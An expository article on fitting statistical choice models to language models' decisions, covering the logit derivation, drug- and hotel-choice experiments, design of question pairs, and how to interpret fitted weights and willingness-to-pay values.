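# Fitting choice models to language models: predicting their decisions and testing what drives them

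## What is a choice model, and why fit one to a language model?

A choice model is a statistical model that uses the attributes of the options to predict the probability that each will be chosen. Economists use choice models to forecast how many commuters will take the train, and market researchers use them to estimate how much buyers would pay for longer battery life. Researchers have recently begun fitting them to large language models. They give the language model many similar choices, record what it picks, and estimate how much each attribute affected its choices.

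Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, posed choices of this kind about drugs. Their prompt gives an objective, the best five-year patient outcome, and describes two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. For example, drug A might have high efficacy, medium adherence, low safety and medium durability, while drug B has medium efficacy, medium adherence, high safety and low durability. The language model has to pick one.

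If the language model picks drug A, we can conclude very little from that one choice. Efficacy may have outweighed safety, or durability may have decided it. The model may also tend to pick whichever drug is listed first, and a second run might have produced B. We can learn much more from several hundred such choices, because the attributes vary from pair to pair. We can see how often a one-level lead in efficacy makes up for a two-level deficit in safety, and whether that depends on the other attributes.

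An attribute is a feature that describes the options (safety), a level is the value it takes in one option (low), and a profile is one option written as a full list of levels. Four attributes with three levels each make 81 profiles and 3,240 different pairs. In 2,025 of those pairs, each drug beats the other on at least one attribute, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. A choice model replaces a table of 2,025 answers with a few weights, one for each attribute, and predicts the language model's choices on untested pairs.

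Those weights are useful in practice because people now ask language models for advice on decisions with something at stake. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where it matters how a language model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. The model may never state that trade-off, and if it does, the statement may not match its decisions.

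### From scores and noise to a formula

Most choice models start from utility, a number that is higher the more the chooser favours an option. The number need not measure pleasure or welfare. A random utility model splits it into a systematic part V, which depends on the attributes, and a random part ε:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

The option with the highest total wins. In the simplest version V is a weighted sum: code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, multiply each level by the weight of its attribute, and add up. Drug A then wins whenever the noise in B's favour is too small to close the gap between the systematic scores. Write d for that gap, V(A) − V(B):

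P(A) = P[ε(B) − ε(A) < d]

To get further, one has to assume something about the noise. The logit model assumes that ε(A) and ε(B) are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Hold ε(A) fixed at some value s. Drug B then loses with probability exp(−exp(−(s + d))). Now average over all values of s, giving each its Gumbel density, exp(−s) × exp(−exp(−s)). With the substitution u = exp(−s), this average becomes the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) for u from zero to infinity, and the result is the logit formula:

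P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Solving the formula for d gives the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). Each attribute therefore adds its own amount to the log-odds. In an invented example, the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.6 for adherence, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for durability. Drug A leads by one level on efficacy and one on durability, ties on adherence, and trails by two levels on safety, so d = 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 0.3 and the probability of choosing A is 57 per cent. Raising A's safety from low to medium increases d to 1.1 and the probability to 75 per cent.

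With more than two options, the same assumption makes each option's probability exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), a survey of the field, the economist Daniel McFadden reports that the Gumbel distribution (he calls it Weibull) is the only independent and identically distributed noise that leads to this formula. Gumbel noise is also easier to compute with. Normally distributed noise gives a very similar curve for two options, but McFadden judged the computation impractical for more than four with the methods of the day.

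The convenience has a drawback, because the logit formula fixes the odds between any two options regardless of what else is on offer. McFadden gives the example of subjects who are indifferent on average between a bicycle and a pony, and are then offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour. One would expect the pony to keep its half of the choices, but the formula gives each of the three options a third. This particular problem does not arise in choices between two drugs, but it may when a language model picks from a list of ten products.

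### Where the method comes from

The idea that a chooser's scores fluctuate is almost a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting twice and gives different answers. He proposed that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, that the reaction varies around a most common value, and that the observer picks the specimen with the stronger reaction at that moment. Thurstone let readers call the reaction psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, and he described the scale on which he placed it as "at best an artificial construct". Because his model doesn't depend on what the reaction is, it can also be applied to a computer program.

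R. Duncan Luce derived the exponential formula separately in 1959, from an axiom about odds that also causes the problem in the pony example. A year later, Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought his and Thurstone's results into economics. McFadden built on those results, prompted by a problem that Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, had encountered while analysing how officials select highway routes. He published the model in 1974 as conditional logit. His travel studies used surveys of commuters, whose options were set by the existing bus service and road network.

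Market researchers were meanwhile developing conjoint analysis, in which respondents rank, rate or choose between hypothetical products. The researcher decides which attribute levels go together, so price need not rise with quality as it tends to in shops. This makes it far easier to separate the effects of different attributes. By the early 1980s, market researchers had begun fitting the logit model to choices between these hypothetical products.

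Psychologists arrived at a similar approach by studying experts. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, used multiple regression to predict a clinician's judgements from the information the clinician had about each patient, such as test scores and symptoms. He used the word "paramorphic" to warn that an equation may reproduce a judgement without copying the process behind it. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the related practice of "policy capturing" to Hammond, who had adapted a framework of his teacher Egon Brunswik to clinical judgement. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked when such an equation would diagnose patients better than the clinician whose judgements it was fitted to.

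Choice experiments on language models take their formula from economics and their use of invented profiles from marketing. Their aim is closest to that of Hoffman's work, since they usually describe one judge at a time.

### What the noise is when the chooser is a language model

McFadden noticed that two different processes lead to the same choice probabilities. In the first, a single subject draws a fresh set of scores for the options on each occasion and picks the highest. In the second, an experimenter draws people at random from a population whose tastes differ but stay fixed, and offers each person one choice. Economists like the second account because it lets everyone be perfectly consistent. Looking back in Access Magazine, McFadden described how people with different tastes switch from one option to another at different tipping points, so the share of travellers on the bus changes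 smoothly with the fare even though no individual wavers. A 70 per cent probability of choosing the bus can then mean that seven people in ten always take it.

That reading does not apply to a language model. If the model picks drug A in 70 per cent of runs, one system with one set of internal parameters has produced both answers. This matches Thurstone's case of a single observer, and in one respect the model fits that case better than any human, because each run can start from a blank context with no memory of the last. Still, something must have varied between runs, or appear to have varied, and there are several possible explanations.

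One is sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as above, then draws a token at random. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total would give the same distribution of draws. So when a language model replies immediately with the letter A or B, at the standard sampling setting, the random utility model literally describes the last step of the computation. However, the computation doesn't guarantee that the difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of attribute differences, so the experiment has to test that.

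Researchers can also adjust this noise in a language model, which they can't do with a commuter. The setting is called temperature, and at zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. Freedman and Toni ran two open-weight language models from 2025, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, at a temperature of 1, excluded the least probable tokens, and sampled every prompt three times. The literal reading is less exact when a language model writes out its reasoning first, because chance then affects every token of the reasoning, and two lines of reasoning can end in different answer letters.

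Prompt variation is another possible source of noise. The choice between the same two drugs may change with the order in which they appear, or with whether safety is at the top or bottom of the list. This may happen even at temperature zero, where repeating a prompt should always give the same answer. Researchers can decide whether to treat this variation as noise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show each pair in both orders and pool the answers into a single probability, so any effect of order ends up in the random part of their model, a version of Thurstone's. One could equally estimate the effect by adding a position term to the systematic part.

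The random part also includes the effects of anything the researcher left out of the model. Suppose a language model rejects any drug with low safety when the alternative is safer, and otherwise chooses the more effective one. It would give the same answer every time, but no set of four weights could reproduce its rule. The step from low to medium safety would have to count for more than any gain in efficacy, while the step from medium to high, which the weights treat as equal, would have to count for less. The fitted model's wrong predictions would then be counted as chance. Yamin and colleagues therefore define their error term to cover unobserved factors in the individual case as well as randomness.

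Researchers can separate some of these causes. Repeating an identical prompt shows how much the answer varies from sampling, and reordering the prompt shows the effect of layout. If the answer stays the same in both tests and the fitted model still predicts the other drug, the fitted model is probably missing something. Differences in taste between choosers matter only if researchers pool several language models into one fit. Freedman and Toni fit a separate choice model for every combination of language model, setting and topic, so these differences do not arise.

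### Predicting, testing and inferring what a model cares about

Researchers fit choice models to language models for different purposes, and a result that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another. The least ambitious purpose is to predict what the language model will choose next. This doesn't require a theory of utility. McFadden remarks that the logit formula "can be used (misused)" without reference to choice theory.

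McFadden's best-known forecast shows that a prediction can be accurate even when the reasoning behind it is partly wrong. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, the official estimate was that it would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. But "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons", he wrote in Access Magazine, because the team had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. Those errors didn't matter to anyone who needed only the total, but they did matter for deciding how much car parking the stations needed.

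A more demanding purpose is to test whether the choices depend on the attributes in a regular way. If they do, a given gain in safety should shift the log-odds of choosing a drug in the same direction and by a similar amount from one pair to the next. An attribute with no bearing on the objective should have little effect, so Freedman and Toni include versions of the drug task in which "packaging symmetry" replaces durability. Predictable choices are not enough to show this regularity, because a language model that always picked the first drug on the page would be perfectly predictable even though the attributes had no effect on its choices. Choices can also depend on the attributes in a regular way and still be nearly random individually, if the weights are small compared with the noise.

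The most ambitious reason to fit a choice model is to infer what the language model cares about. Mazeika and colleagues ask language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They treat a utility model that fits the answers well as evidence of a value system. Freedman and Toni claim only that language models behave as if local priorities guided them within a narrow kind of task.

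These claims differ partly because the prompts differ. The drug prompt supplies a goal, so a large weight on efficacy indicates that the language model treats efficacy as a good means to the patient outcome it has to optimise. A system that follows instructions well but has no concern for patients could produce the same weights. Asking the language model which state of the world it would prefer leaves the goal open, although the answer may still depend on how it interprets such an unusual question.

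Beliefs also make the inference harder. A language model that declares a patient ill may assign the illness a high probability, or it may assign a low probability but treat missing the illness as a very serious error. Yamin and colleagues therefore first ask for the probability of illness, then estimate how seriously the model treats errors. The drug task doesn't separate the two, so its fitted weights mix the model's beliefs about drugs with any preferences it may have.

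All three purposes differ from using language models as stand-ins for human respondents. In such simulations, a researcher prompts the language model to answer as a shopper or a voter would, and judges the answers by how well they match those of real people. If the language model is less sensitive to price than human buyers are, the simulation has failed. When researchers study the language model itself, its lower sensitivity to price is a finding, which they can check by offering the same language model more choices.

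## How is the experiment designed and the model fitted?

Freedman and Toni built their benchmark from 500 pairs of profiles, 400 for fitting the choice model and 100 for testing its predictions. Every pair involves a trade-off, with each drug rated higher than the other on something. If one drug were at least as good on everything, any set of positive weights would predict the same answer, and choosing that drug would show only that the language model prefers high ratings to low ones.

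They then write out each pair in several themes, including drugs, policy and software. In the policy theme, the language model is told to seek the best five-year community outcome, and it compares two policies on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. In the software theme, the objective is the best five-year production-engineering outcome for a small team, and the attributes are capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. A regularity that appears in every theme can't come from something peculiar to medical text. The objectives are deliberately vague because a precise one could make one option correct, and the experiment would then measure skill instead of priorities.

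The other two themes are controls. They keep the drug task but replace durability with packaging symmetry or label border thickness, in the same place in the list and with the same levels. Only the meaning of the attribute changes, so a language model that just counted the word "high" would give packaging symmetry as much weight as durability.

Freedman and Toni present each pair in four versions. They use four fixed attribute orders and assign two of them to each pair. For each order, they write one prompt with the first profile as option A and another with the labels swapped. Option A always comes first on the page. Every attribute occupies every position once across the four orders, so if the orders occur equally often, no attribute can gain an overall advantage just from being listed first. The orders don't balance which attributes are adjacent, though, because efficacy and adherence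 are next to each other in all four.

For each theme and model setting, Freedman and Toni sample every prompt three times, which gives 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing. They run four language models with and without extended reasoning, which makes eight settings. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano (2025), they set the reasoning effort to minimal or low, and for Qwen3-14B (2025), they switch its thinking mode off or on. For Ministral-3-14B (2025), they use two separately trained versions, so a difference between its two settings may come from the training rather than from the reasoning. Eight settings and five themes make 40 separate fits, based on 192,000 answers in all, with another 48,000 for testing.

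The prompt states the objective, lists the attributes, and shows the two profiles. It instructs the language model to reply in one line, without explanation, with a letter and the single most important attribute, such as "A. Safety." Because the letter comes first, a language model without extended reasoning chooses an option before naming an attribute. However, it has already read that it must name one, which might encourage it to base its choice on a single attribute. The benchmark has no version of the prompt without this request, so it can't show whether this happens.

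In a second prompt, sent in a fresh context, Freedman and Toni show the language model the same two profiles and ask for a score between 0 and 1 for how decisive each attribute difference is. They compare these scores with the fitted choice model but never use them to fit it. They also repeat the whole procedure with a less uniform task, in which GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B choose a cyber-resilience plan for a mid-sized hospital based on six attributes.

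### From counts to weights

For each prompt t, the data consist of a count y, the number of times out of three that the language model chose A. Freedman and Toni treat this count as binomial, which means that the three answers are independent and each has the same probability p of being A. That is reasonable for separate runs of the same prompt. The choice model then ties p to the attributes:

logit(p) = b₀ + Σ b × d

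Here logit(p) is the log-odds of choosing A, and the sum runs over the four attributes. For each attribute, b is the weight and d is A's level minus B's level, which ranges from −2 (A is low and B is high) to 2 (A is high and B is low). The intercept b₀ is the log-odds of choosing A when the two options have the same level on every attribute.

To fit the model, a computer searches for the intercept and weights that make the observed counts most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and the quantity to maximise is the sum over all prompts of

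y ln(p) + (3 − y) ln(1 − p)

At the maximum, the predicted number of A answers equals the actual number, and for each attribute, the prediction errors y − 3p, multiplied by the differences d, sum to zero. If the model predicted too few A answers where A scores higher on safety, this sum would be positive, and a larger weight on safety would fit better. Freedman and Toni add no penalty for large weights, which works only because the answers contain noise. If a weighted sum predicted every answer correctly, doubling all the weights would always improve the fit, and the search would never converge.

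In an invented example, the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.6 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, and the intercept is 0.1. Drug A is one level better than the other drug on both efficacy and adherence, two levels worse on safety, and equal on durability.

| Term | Weight | A's level minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
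| Durability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Intercept | | | +0.1 |
| Log-odds of A | | | +0.5 |

A log-odds of 0.5 for choosing A corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 per cent. In three samples, the language model would choose A all three times with probability 24 per cent, twice with 44 per cent, once with 27 per cent and never with 5 per cent.

An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference, as shown in the last column. The fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the choice. The choice model predicts A, so the driver here is efficacy. Safety contributes equally, but towards B. Freedman and Toni also use the predicted choice in their main results, but in some later analyses, including most of those that hide or neutralise attributes, they use the language model's actual choice. If the language model had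 picked B in this example, the driver under that definition would be safety.

If the labels are swapped, the profile that was A becomes B and all four differences change sign, but the intercept stays the same. The log-odds of A are now 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which gives A a probability of 43 per cent. The profile now labelled B is therefore chosen 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when it was labelled A, and the label accounts for the difference. Because every pair appears in both orders, each difference that favours A in the data is matched by an equal one that favours B. The intercept therefore captures any constant preference for A, which would otherwise inflate the weight of some attribute.

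The intercept can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the option the language model reads first, because option A always comes first. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a study of how language models rank jokes and moral dilemmas, separates the two effects by randomising both the labels and the order of presentation, which requires more prompts per pair. It also varies the wording of the instructions.

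Freedman and Toni's model has no term for attribute order. If a language model gives extra weight to the first attribute listed, its weight for safety depends on whether safety comes first, and the fitted weight is an average over the orders in the data. That average may be what a researcher wants for describing the benchmark as a whole, but it would poorly predict the language model's choices for someone who always lists safety first.

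With more than two options, a single intercept can't capture the effect of position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop on a mock website that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached tags such as "Sponsored". Their logit model has terms for the row and the columns, plus a constant for each product that captures the appeal of anything they didn't vary, such as a familiar brand. The drug profiles don't need these constants because they have no names and no features beyond the four ratings.

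### Which pairs to show

Freedman and Toni sample their pairs and discard those without a trade-off. Survey researchers often construct the set of questions more deliberately. In an orthogonal design, the attributes are uncorrelated across the questions, so a high price, for instance, doesn't tend to come with high quality. An efficient design selects the questions that should give the most precise estimates of the weights. But in a logit model, that precision depends on the weights themselves, so the researcher has to guess them beforehand.

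An efficient design can perform badly when the guess behind it is wrong. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, simulated travellers choosing between two trips that differed in time and cost, and compared ten designs of 200 questions each. An efficient design based on a guess that travellers value an hour at $20 gave the most precise estimates when the true value was between $10 and $30, but the least precise when it was below $5 or above $40. Its questions clustered around trades that are nearly even for someone who values an hour at $20, and someone with a very different value finds those trades easy. The random design worked over the whole range. Walker and colleagues judged that it arguably performed as well as any, and would do better still without the questions in which one trip is both faster and cheaper.

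The argument for random designs is even stronger with language models, because nobody can reliably guess how much weight a newly released model will give each attribute, and another thousand questions cost little and cause no fatigue. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) uses a random design on a large scale, with 10,000 scenarios in which GPT models choose between immigrants described by nine attributes, including language skill, profession and country of origin.

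Removing the pairs without a trade-off disturbs the balance of a random design. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2015), in *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences*, calculated that 38.3 per cent of all possible pairs in this format, with four attributes at three levels, contain an option that is at least as good as the other on every attribute. Once these pairs are removed, a profile that is better on efficacy is slightly more likely to be worse on safety, because it has to be worse on something. If the remaining pairs are equally likely, the correlation between any two attribute differences is about −0.19, which is weak enough for the fit to separate the attributes' effects easily.

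Studies disagree about how much harm the discarded pairs would have done. Bliemer and colleagues found that including them can bias the estimated weights, mainly by changing their overall size relative to the noise. The logit model assumes the same noise in every question, but people choose almost without error when one option is plainly better. Walker and colleagues found no such bias, but they simulated travellers with the same amount of noise in every question, so the bias could not arise in this way. Language models might or might not choose with less noise when one option is plainly better, and excluding the pairs avoids the problem in either case.

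The same pairs can still be useful in a separate test. Survey researchers often include one to catch inattentive respondents, although *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* reports that in all but one scenario, such questions and repeated ones detected bad answers considerably less well than a test based on the likelihood of the whole set of responses. With language models, the failures are interesting in themselves. When Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the higher-rated product, while GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7 per cent of the time. A benchmark made up entirely of trade-offs can't reveal this kind of error directly.

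### Sampled answers or token probabilities

In three samples of a prompt, the model can choose A only zero, one, two or three times. Estimating a 62 per cent probability with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 94 samples. When a language model answers with a single letter, a researcher can instead read off the probability it assigns to A as the next token. This takes one query instead of many, and the researcher could even fit the weights by ordinary linear regression on the log-odds.

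The first obstacle is that token probabilities are not available for every model. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but similar data were not available for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities, where available, may approximate how often each answer would appear if the same query were repeated many times.

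This approximation fails if the language model doesn't begin its reply with the letter. The model may open with "I would choose" or refuse, and the probabilities of A and B as first tokens then describe a reply it was unlikely to give. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with text answers in models trained to follow instructions. It concludes that the probabilities heavily misrepresent the text answers and are more sensitive to the prompt's format. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the mismatch is larger in models that are worse at following instructions. Current models follow instructions well, and a rigid one-line format like the drug prompt's should reduce the problem further.

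With extended reasoning, the probability of A just before the answer may be 99 per cent after one line of reasoning and 2 per cent after another, so one has to run the model repeatedly to find out how often each occurs. Half of Freedman and Toni's settings involve reasoning, so they had a good reason to sample answers in every setting.

Sampling can also distort the answers. For the two open-weight models, Freedman and Toni used a cut-off of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. If a language model gives A a probability of 96 per cent and B the rest, B is never sampled. A logit model fitted to such answers will tend to have somewhat larger weights than the underlying probabilities support.

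Researchers can also measure a preference without asking a question, by comparing the probabilities that a language model assigns to two whole texts. This suits models that haven't learned to follow instructions, but for stronger models it can be worse than asking. In a test of sensitivity to emphasis in sentences, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found that asking the model to choose between two sentences was far more accurate than comparing probabilities for the larger Gemma 4 models, but performed poorly for small models. Unlike the drug task, this test had right answers, so it shows only which method better reveals what a language model can do.

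### Allowing the language model to decline

The drug prompt requires a choice between two drugs, so a single answer looks the same whether the preference behind it was strong, weak or absent. Repeating the prompt recovers some of this information, because an indifferent language model should split its answers when the labels change or the software draws a new sample.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give neutral answers, which forced choice may conceal. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through dilemmas that pit courses of action against each other. In one version the model had to choose a side, and in the other it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". In the abstract comparisons, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per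 cent across models. The models also differed widely in the dilemmas, where Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still took sides, while variants of Mistral-3-8B almost never did.

The extra answers also changed the conclusions. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation between its value preferences in abstract comparisons and in forced-choice dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when neutral answers were allowed in the abstract comparisons. When they were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues ranked values using only the decisive answers, and some models gave hardly any.

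"Depends" is a sensible reply to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, but much less so when the prompt supplies a goal and four ratings for each drug. So we can't conclude that most answers about drugs are arbitrary as well. Even so, adding a neutral option and discarding the neutral answers would be a mistake. If the language model declines the close calls, only the easy choices remain, and it will look more decisive than it is. It is better to treat "neither" as a third option with its own score in the logit model and estimate that score from the data. Freedman and Toni's forced choices avoid this complication, and their weights describe what the language model does when it has to pick.

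### How many problems are enough

The precision of a weight depends on the number of answers, how much the attribute varies, and how evenly matched the options are, because an answer that was nearly certain in advance adds little information. If the invented weights above were the true ones, one answer to each of 400 pairs would give standard errors of roughly 0.11 to 0.13. These are small enough to distinguish efficacy (1.2) from safety (0.6), but the gap of 0.1 between durability and adherence would be smaller than its standard error. With 4,800 independent answers, the standard errors would fall to between 0.03 and 0.04, and this gap would become detectable.

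The 4,800 answers aren't fully independent, however, because they come from only 400 pairs. If a language model treats a pair in a way the weights don't capture, all twelve answers to it shift together. The real precision is therefore somewhere between the two calculations, and once each prompt has a few samples, money is better spent on new pairs. Freedman and Toni partly allow for this. They resample whole problems to calculate the uncertainty in how consistent the answers to one problem are. But for the agreement rates in the hospital task, they count all 1,200 test answers separately, which makes those intervals too narrow.

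The fitted model uses only the differences between levels, so it treats high against medium the same as medium against low. If one also ignores which drug has which label, the 2,025 possible pairs reduce to 232 patterns of differences. With 400 randomly drawn pairs for fitting, about five in six test problems should repeat a pattern from the fitting data, though usually with other levels. A good test score therefore shows that the weights carry over to new profiles, but it is a weaker test of whether they carry over to new kinds of trade-off. The hospital task has six attributes, which allow many more patterns, so its test is harder in this respect.

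Testing whether a logistic regression on a language model's choices recovers the right weights requires knowing those weights, and normally nobody does. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, created a case in which they did. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights on five attributes of some product, and trained Qwen3 models to choose as those characters would. One character, for example, chose between washing machines according to noise, price and three other features. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights.

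Atkinson and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the trained model's new choices. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the fitted and intended weights was 0.82 early in training and 0.92 later. The remaining discrepancy may come as much from imperfect learning as from the estimation, so these correlations may understate the method's accuracy. But the characters' preferences were designed as weighted sums, and a language model without this training may not choose between drugs that way.

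## What do the fitted weights mean?

Atkinson and colleagues compared fitted and intended weights by correlation, which depends on the pattern of the weights but not their overall size. That size is harder to interpret because choices determine it only relative to the noise.

To see why, give the noise a size of its own, σ:

U(A) = V(A) + σ × ε(A)

The probability of choosing A then becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ))

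where d is still the gap between the systematic scores. Suppose one chooser has weights of 1.2 for efficacy and 0.6 for safety, with σ = 1, and another has weights of 2.4 and 1.2, with σ = 2. The second cares twice as much about everything and is twice as noisy, so d/σ is the same for every pair of drugs, and so is every choice probability. Asking more questions would never tell them apart. Researchers therefore set σ to 1 by convention, and each weight they report is really a weight divided by the noise. In the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, this convention comes with a warning that "not identifiable" doesn't mean "not existing". The noise still has a size, but the choices can't reveal it.

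With a language model, a researcher can change σ directly by changing the sampling temperature. If the model answers immediately with a letter, and the software doesn't exclude improbable tokens, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice. A safety weight of 0.6 at a temperature of 1 becomes 1.2 at a temperature of 0.5, and the probability of choosing drug A rises from 62 to 73 per cent, even though the model itself is the same.

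Running every model at the same temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the noise also includes the effects of prompt layout and of everything the choice model leaves out. If two language models have the same priorities but one applies them less consistently, that model's weights will all be smaller. Economists have the same problem with people. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) discusses the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is variation in how randomly they choose, which scales all of a person's weights up or down by the same factor.

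Ratios avoid the problem, because σ divides both weights and cancels. They can show, for example, that one level of efficacy counts twice as much as one level of safety for a given language model. But GPT-5-mini's larger safety weight doesn't show that it cares more about safety than Qwen3-14B.

Researchers can still compare two language models with a joint fit, which Davis, Burton and Kragt describe for two groups of survey respondents who have the same preferences but different amounts of noise. The joint fit would use a single set of weights for both models, plus one number for how noisy the second is relative to the first. If two separate sets of weights fit hardly any better, the models probably make the same trade-offs and differ only in noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt also repeat a warning that the data may not separate noise from preferences in more flexible choice models, which let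 both vary from person to person.

Another option is to compare only the direction of the weights. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of how people divide their day to 4,307 American survey respondents and to five language models told to answer as those people. It compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions. For working time, Claude 3.7's weights had a similarity of 0.78 to the human weights, while Qwen 2.5's were below zero for work, leisure and sleep. The weights describe how age, income or race shifts the simulated day, so they reflect the models' assumptions about people rather than what the models would choose themselves. The formula printed in the paper makes each activity's share of the day proportional to its score and sets the score of "other" activities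 to zero. That would leave no time for them, but respondents spent 349 minutes a day on them. The numbers make sense only if the fitted version exponentiates the scores, as a logit model does.

### What a language model would pay for a harbour view

If one of the attributes is a price, ratios of weights can be expressed in money. Suppose a harbour view adds b(view) to a room's score and each extra dollar subtracts b(price). A price increase of w exactly offsets the view when b(price) × w = b(view), so the willingness to pay is

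w = b(view) / b(price)

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated this for hotel rooms. They took seven attributes from Masiero, Heo and Pan's 2015 study of guests at a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. A room has a city or harbour view and is on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor. Access to the hotel club, wine and beer in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and free cancellation are each either included or not. The price runs from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. This makes 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 choices. In their prompt, the language model is an assistant whose user relies on it for all decisions, and it may answer only A or B. They ran each choice at temperature zero, then again with the two rooms swapped.

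The latest version of the study covers Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. The first version used Gemini 3 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because it doesn't allow a temperature of zero. They also tried and dropped four smaller models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Haiku model. With these, the choice model often explained very little, the language model picked the first room regardless of its attributes, or the fitted weight implied a preference for higher prices. The results therefore show that some language models have a usable willingness to pay, but not that most do.

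The published coefficients are enough to recalculate the values. With the rooms swapped, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a weight of 2.27 for the harbour view and −10.67 for price. These are weights per standard deviation, because Reusens and colleagues standardised the attributes before fitting. Every room appears exactly once, so the standard deviations follow from the design: 0.5 for the view, which half the rooms have, and HK$565.7 for the price. Then

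- the harbour view adds 2.27 / 0.5 = 4.54 to the score;
- each Hong Kong dollar subtracts 10.67 / 565.7 = 0.01886;
- the willingness to pay is 4.54 / 0.01886 = HK$241.

The value for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original order was HK$264. HK$241 also appears in the first version of the study, but as the value for Gemini 3 Pro in the original order.

The table shows the values in Hong Kong dollars for the swapped order, next to Masiero, Heo and Pan's estimates for hotel guests.

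| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 193 | 365 | 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 28 | 4 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 517 | 211 | 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,259 | 378 | 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,234 | 747 | 403 | 122 |

The same calculation reproduces every value for Gemini, but not three of the values for the other models. GPT-4o's published coefficients imply HK$626 for free cancellation, not the HK$747 in the table. Llama's coefficients, 0.53 for the view and 0.28 for the floor, imply HK$363 and HK$15. Swapping these two coefficients gives the values in the table, so one of the published tables probably has the view and floor entries reversed.

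Comparing raw weights across these models can also be misleading. Gemini's weight for club access is three times Llama's (6.83 against 2.23), but its weight for price is more than six times Llama's, so club access is worth less than half as much money to Gemini. Most of Gemini's weights are larger because a weighted sum describes its choices better. Gemini's intercept, which reflects position bias, is also larger in absolute value (2.89 against 1.93), but the favoured position is worth only about HK$153 to Gemini, compared with HK$662 to Llama.

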